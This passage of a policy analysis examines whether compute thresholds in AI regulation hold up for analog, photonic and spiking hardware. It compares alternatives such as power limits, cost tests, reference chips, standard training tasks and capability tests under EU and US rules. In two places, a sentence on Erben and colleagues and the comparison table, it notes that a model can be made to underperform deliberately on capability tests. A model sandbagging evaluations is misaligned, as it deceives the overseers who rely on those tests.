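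### Analog and spiking hardware

To find out how much an analog operation adds to a model's capability compared with a GPU operation, researchers would have to train the same network with the same data on an analog machine and a GPU, count the operations in the same way and compare the losses. They would then have to repeat this with larger networks to see whether the gap grows. The precision studies described here used digital arithmetic, so they can't be used to make this comparison.

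The analog and spiking experiments described earlier do not either. Nokia's photonic chip trained a network of 24 weights, which is far too small for a scaling law. Abreu and colleagues ran their language model on Loihi 2, Intel's spiking chip, but did not train it there.

A value of 0.8 per operation is probably too optimistic for analog training, unless digital circuits handle the sensitive steps. It treats an analog memory cell that is accurate to about 4 bits as if it held a 4-bit number, but digital engineers can control rounding errors much better than analog engineers can control their cells. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* attributes part of its method's success to rounding that makes the errors in the weight adjustments average out to zero, which doesn't happen with an analog cell that is consistently off. Treating the cell as a 4-bit number does have some theoretical support,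 since Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that noise in a model or its data affects the loss predictably.

A spiking chip might differ in the other direction. If it could skip silent neurons during training without making the model worse, it would reach the same loss with fewer operations. Each operation would then contribute more to capability than a GPU operation does, so a threshold based on operations performed would be too lenient.

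### Hooker's objections and the replies

Sara Hooker wrote her critique as head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian model developer Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* is a short version for policymakers. Thresholds could bring Cohere's models under regulation, so the company has an interest in the outcome, but readers can check Hooker's arguments independently.

She argues that governments never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. That would have required predicting when dangerous abilities appear, but scaling laws predict only the loss, and often from fewer than 100 models. Her best example is the White House order's lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it by a factor of six without clearly being riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological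 data below half of the training set.

Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should only be a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of what those models can do should then determine which safeguards they need. They compare this approach to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks.

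This is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers mainly face extra reporting and testing. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter never selects them for testing. Erben and colleagues point to the Commission's power to designate such models directly, a power that California regulators lack.

Erben and colleagues partly accept the complaint that the numbers are arbitrary. They suggest using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. If that is right, even the higher threshold would soon cover far more than 20 models. They also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, which would address this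 problem better than a single increase.

Defenders of compute as a proxy for capability have become less confident about how long it will remain useful. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual. A year later, Erben and colleagues wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened, and that algorithmic breakthroughs "tend to occur suddenly". They still consider compute the best measure available before a model is released, because benchmark scores come too late and developers can deliberately make a model underperform.

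Neither side examines unusual hardware closely. Hooker says one advantage of counting operations is that the count is the same on any hardware, but it differs on chips that skip zeros. Heim and Koessler say they are "agnostic" about the type of operation, but their evidence comes from models trained on digital chips. Hooker also objects that the laws don't specify how to measure operations. Erben and colleagues answer that the hardware-based method gives consistent results for any network design or number format. That method works only if the chip has a known peak speed, which Microsoft's analog optical computer doesn't have.

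### Improvements that need no new hardware

A model can also become more capable without more training operations or new hardware. Hooker reports that the best score among models with up to 13 billion weights on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Part of that gain may have come from longer training, which adds operations, but developers also improved their data and methods.

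Training after the main run can take very little computing power. In one example from Erben and colleagues, the developers of Tülu 405B, an open model built on Llama 3.1, trained it to prefer better answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 operations and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The original training took roughly 80,000 times as many operations. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation could keep capable models below the thresholds.

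Developers and users can also use more computation when the model answers a question (inference-time computation). The model might reason through the problem at length, or write several answers and pick the best. Suppose it solves a problem 20% of the time and a program can check each answer. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Answering takes ten times as many operations, but the training compute stays the same.

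Hooker cites an estimate that improvements of this kind can help as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. Heim and Koessler give the same range for improvements made after the main training run, but both papers draw on the same 2023 study, so their agreement doesn't make the estimate more certain. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run and consider later improvements when testing the model. Erben and colleagues also leave out the compute used to generate answers for customers, but they include it when the developer uses the answers for further training.

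A developer could achieve all of these gains on the H100s it already has. If a model below a threshold is surprisingly capable, inspectors should therefore check its data, training method and inference-time computation before they suspect unusual hardware.

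## Definitions that do not depend on the hardware

Regulators will have to revise their thresholds as training methods improve, and they could then write definitions that suit more than one kind of machine. They could keep counting operations but define them more broadly, compare each machine with a reference chip, or time each machine on a standard training task. They could also replace operation counts with measures of electrical power, spending or what the finished model can do. Existing rules already contain parts of most of these approaches.

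### One operation for every technology

The smallest change would keep operations as the unit and explain how to count them on any machine. The definition could read:

> A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, whatever physical process performs it. A machine therefore performs two operations each time it applies a weight to an input.

An annex would then settle the choices for each technology:

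- On a digital chip, count every non-zero weight, whether or not the chip skips the zeros.
- In analog memory, count each weight once per result, however many cells hold it and however often the chip repeats the measurement to reduce noise.
- On a spiking chip, count only the connections that carry a message.

The speed of Microsoft's analog optical computer would still depend on which operations are counted. It is 78 million operations per second if only finished answers count, 700 million if only the nine rounds that the signal takes to settle count, and 25.6 billion if every round of the signal counts. The middle figure is the most sensible, because a digital computer simulating the machine would have to calculate those nine rounds. But the annex would need a sentence written just for this machine, and another for the next unusual design.

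The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried a broad definition for chips in 2022 and dropped it a year later to simplify the calculation. A new version could avoid the old one's double-counting, but designers would look for loopholes in it. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition encourages designs "that comply technically" while defeating the purpose of the count. For example, if the definition doesn't count repeated measurements, a designer could change the weights slightly between passes and describe ten calculations as ten readings of one result.

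### A reference chip or a standard task

Officials already use well-known chips as a shorthand. In the summary of its January 2026 licensing rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the products covered as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", along with weaker chips. The legal text then defines them by TPP and memory bandwidth, so the rule gives no way to find the equivalent of a machine that lacks those quantities. A law could make the comparison itself the definition:

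> A machine's capacity is the number of H100s that would do the same work in the same time.

A rule that refers to "the same work" has to specify which work, because an exporter would otherwise choose the measure that gave the lowest figure. The 305 Groq chips that could hold a 70-gigabyte language model in their on-chip memory equal about 116 H200s by TPP. They equal 16 by the speed at which they could write text for a single user, and half of one by memory capacity.

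Once it does, officials no longer need the reference chip, except as a convenient unit. They can measure the work directly:

> Training throughput is the number of tokens per second that a machine processes while training the reference network on the reference data, provided the network reaches the reference loss.

MLCommons, a computer industry consortium, already runs such a test. Its MLPerf Training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. A spiking machine is hard to test this way because it may run the reference network badly but train a different network well. MLPerf's "open" division lets entrants change the model, and a regulator could allow the same as long as the final loss was comparable. The score would then depend partly on the skill of the entrant's engineers.

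Measured throughput is also easy to understate. A theoretical peak is an upper limit on a chip's performance, whereas a test result depends on the software supplied. A manufacturer seeking an export licence could submit slow software and release a faster version after the sale. The independent laboratories that test chips under the January rule could run the training task, but to detect deliberately slow software, their staff would have to write their own. For a chip as unusual as Intel's Loihi 2, that could take a specialist team months.

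### One model, two machines

The choice of measure matters most when two machines do the same work with very different amounts of electricity. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. A developer with 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could process 3.3 million tokens per second and finish in about 60 days. If each GPU accounts for 1,400 watts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site draws 70 megawatts and uses about 100 gigawatt-hours over the run.

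Now suppose that a photonic machine, far beyond any that exists today, could train the same model on the same data, to the same loss and in the same 60 days, with a tenth of the electricity. It has 25,000 processors, each with four times the advertised peak speed of an H100. But they run at 20% utilisation, so each does the work of two H100s.

| Measure | GPU cluster | Photonic machine | Photonic machine's score in H100s |
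|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | 70 megawatts | 7 megawatts | 5,000 |
| Throughput on the training task | 3.3 million tokens per second | 3.3 million tokens per second | 50,000 |
| Equivalence, by training speed | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 processors, each worth two H100s | 50,000 |
| Equivalence, by advertised peak | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 processors, each worth four H100s | 100,000 |

Both machines produce the same model, so the photonic machine should count as 50,000 H100s. Measuring by electrical power undercounts it tenfold. If a law covered sites above 70 megawatts, an owner could install ten photonic machines, with the training capacity of 500,000 H100s, without exceeding the limit. Measuring by advertised peak performance overcounts the machine because it assumes that photonic processors are as easy to keep busy as GPUs.

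### Electrical power

Despite this error, power has advantages that the other measures lack. An electricity meter works the same way whether the machine calculates with transistors, light or analog currents. The operator knows the figure years ahead, because it has to arrange the supply before it can open the site. Erben and colleagues list energy tracking and satellite images among the ways to find clusters that nobody has declared. A power rule could be very short:

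> A site is covered if it can supply more than 70 megawatts to machines that train AI models.

A data centre that trains models on some days and serves customers on others would be a hard case, though the words "can supply" would probably cover it. The more serious objection is that a power limit favours the most efficient hardware, which is usually also the newest. This is already true of GPUs. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs about 0.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt and the H100 about 1.4 trillion, so a site using the same amount of power gained almost 80% in computing speed within one generation. Lightmatter's Envise is less efficient than the H100, at about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, so a power rule based on the H100 would overstate its speed by about 70%.

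Energy is more useful for checking a figure obtained another way. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could work out a developer's hardware hours from the electricity it used, then compare the result with the reported training compute. For the GPU cluster in the example, 100 gigawatt-hours at 1,400 watts per GPU comes to about 71 million GPU-hours, which gives 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. The same calculation would give only 10^25 for the photonic machine's 10 gigawatt-hours. Erben and colleagues treat a more than tenfold gap between estimates as evidence of non-compliance, so an honest photonic developer would be right at that threshold, though it could explain the gap by showing inspectors the machine.

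Exporters seeking case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule must already report a chip's "peak power consumption at max TPP", along with its TPP, memory figures and interconnect bandwidth. BIS sets no limit on power. Power is also not among the figures that the testing laboratory must specifically confirm, although the laboratory must certify in general that the application describes the chip's technical capabilities accurately.

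The power figure could reveal a chip whose TPP leaves out most of its arithmetic. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and draws 700 watts, or about 23 points per watt. Suppose a hybrid chip draws 200 watts, 190 for a photonic part and 10 for a digital part with a TPP of 160. An official who saw 0.8 points per watt should ask what the rest of the chip is doing. But the applicant reports power "at max TPP", and if only the digital part counts towards TPP, the applicant could switch off the photonic part and report 10 watts. That would give 16 points per watt, which looks normal. BIS could fix this by asking for the highest power the chip can draw in any mode.

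### Money

Training costs are as independent of the hardware as electricity is, and a law could set a limit in dollars:

> A model is covered if the computing used to train it would have cost more than $100 million at market rents.

New York's RAISE Act originally contained a cost test. Erben and colleagues estimate that the EU threshold of 10^25 operations corresponds to about $7 million. They consider a cost threshold feasible but see "little upside" in it, partly because the price of computing falls. By their figures, a dollar buys about 1.35 times as many operations each year, so $7 million would buy 4.5 × 10^25 operations after five years. Falling prices would be less of a problem for a law meant to cover the most expensive models of the time.

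It is also unclear which costs to include. DeepSeek estimated that training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and leaving out earlier research and experiments. At the rate Erben and colleagues used, the same training would have cost about $2.3 million. Including salaries and failed experiments would raise either figure considerably.

A photonic machine that a developer built for its own use would be even harder to price, because nobody rents out such machines. An appraiser could use the cost of renting H100s to do the same work, but would first need an equivalence test. Using the developer's own running costs would partly repeat the error of the power measure, since the machine uses a tenth of the electricity.

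The revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois avoid these problems. Accountants already calculate a company's revenue, and the type of chip doesn't affect it. California's law also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't get around the test by training through a small subsidiary.

But a developer's revenue is a poor guide to what its models can do. A new company can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it earns anything. In all three states, the revenue test also applies in addition to the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a court decided that a photonic machine performs no "integer or floating-point operations", a model trained on it would not be a frontier model, whatever its developer's revenue. A revenue test could close this gap only if legislators made it an alternative to the operation count, but the law would then also cover harmless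 models from every large company.

### Tests of the finished model

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), takes the most direct approach. It instructs agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of military networks, decides which models qualify. The order contains no compute figure and no public definition of "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service notes.

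Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a mandatory licence. The administration finished the framework around its 1 August deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and the framework was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

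A test of this kind treats the GPU cluster and the photonic machine in the example the same way, since both produce the same model. It would also cover a model that became capable through better data or training methods. However, the order's version is narrow and would not cover a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Secrecy makes the test harder to cheat, but developers can't tell in advance whether they will be covered. This matters less while participation is voluntary. A mandatory law would need a public standard, which might read:

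> A model is covered if it passes three of the tests in the annex, using the best tools and instructions available to the testing body.

Whether a model passes can still depend on how much computation the testers allow. If a model succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt and 89% of the time with ten, it meets a 50% pass mark with ten attempts but not with one. Erben and colleagues add that results depend on the phrasing of the questions and that most benchmarks cover narrow subjects. They suggest using a varied "basket of benchmarks" and standard instructions to reduce these problems.

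Capability tests can't be used before training, because there is no model to test. A developer can forecast a model's scores from those of smaller models, but such forecasts are least reliable for abilities not seen in earlier models. A law that relied only on tests could not require safeguards, such as protecting the weights from theft, until the developer already had a model that needed them.

### What the EU can change without a new law

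The EU's rules already combine a compute threshold with capability tests. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations creates only a presumption that the model has those capabilities.

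A provider can contest that presumption. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it may submit test results or forecasts to show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, though it can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. The Commission compares the model with the leading models at the time, so the required level rises as models improve.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when technology makes this necessary, and it gives "increased hardware efficiency" as an example. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which change less essential parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. It can clearly change the number 10^25. Whether it could replace floating-point operations with another unit is less certain, because a separate article defines that term and Article 51(3) gives no power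 to rewrite it. The safer course would be to keep the present threshold and add an indicator beside it:

> A model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities if a digital computer would need more than 10^25 floating-point operations to carry out the same training.

This would cover the photonic machine in the example. It would be less clear for a machine built around a continuous physical process, because a digital simulation needs more operations when it divides time into smaller steps. The Commission would have to specify how closely the simulation should match the machine.

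The Act also gives a standard for judging such additions. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and could take into account how many users the model may affect. A limit on electricity would be hard to defend by that standard if machines differed tenfold in efficiency.

The Commission can designate individual models using the criteria in Annex XIII. As adopted in 2024, the annex lists the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results, and the numbers of business and private users. It also lists training compute, which may be measured in floating-point operations or indicated by a combination of cost, time and energy. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained on a photonic machine without first deciding how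 many operations the machine performed. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also lets the Commission amend the annex by delegated act.

The drawback is that designation under these criteria applies only once the Commission informs the provider. Under the compute threshold, by contrast, providers must estimate their total compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will exceed the threshold. A designated provider must wait six months to request a reassessment, so a mistaken designation could burden it for at least that long.

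The Commission's priorities for 2026 include a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The criteria for systemic risk and the reporting of energy use were among the subjects given lower priority, and it was unclear at the time of the summary whether they would be postponed beyond 2026.

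### How the options compare

| Option | Is the result clear in law? | Can developers know it before training? | How could they game it? | What would officials have to update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition of an operation | Yes, once the annex covers the machine | Yes, for conventional networks | Design around the annex | The annex, for each new technology |
| Reference chip | Only if the rule names a task | Yes | Choose a favourable comparison | The reference chip |
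| Standard training task | Yes, after a test | Yes, if the machine exists | Submit slow software | The task, as training methods change |
| Electrical power | Yes | Yes | Use efficient hardware | The limit, as efficiency improves |
| Training cost | Only if the rule lists the costs | Roughly | Rent from an affiliate at a low price | The limit, as prices fall |
| Tested capabilities | Only with published tests | No | Make the model underperform | The tests, continually |

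For chips and clusters, the standard task is the most promising replacement because it measures the training work that the controls are meant to limit. But it is too slow and expensive to run on every product. Officials could keep TPP for digital chips, since exporters can calculate it from a data sheet, and require the standard task only when a chip has analog or photonic parts or an unusual ratio of power to TPP.

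Rules for AI models need a number before training and a test afterwards. The operation count calculated from the network's design is still the best early measure, since it doesn't depend on how the hardware works. If the count misses a capable model, giving regulators the power to designate that model directly is a better remedy than writing a more elaborate definition of an operation.

The European Commission and Erben and colleagues broadly favour this arrangement. The Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. It calls compute an imperfect proxy and has left open the option of using benchmarks to identify general-purpose models. To reduce the work of updating the threshold, Erben and colleagues suggest linking it to the largest known training run, for example by setting it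 at a tenth of that run's compute. That would work only if developers disclosed their largest runs and counted the compute in the same way.

American state legislators have kept the operation count and added revenue as a criterion, while the federal government relies on secret tests of one kind of capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts testing but objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations, because these centres don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Congressional Research Service points out another weakness, that major developers can decline to take part.
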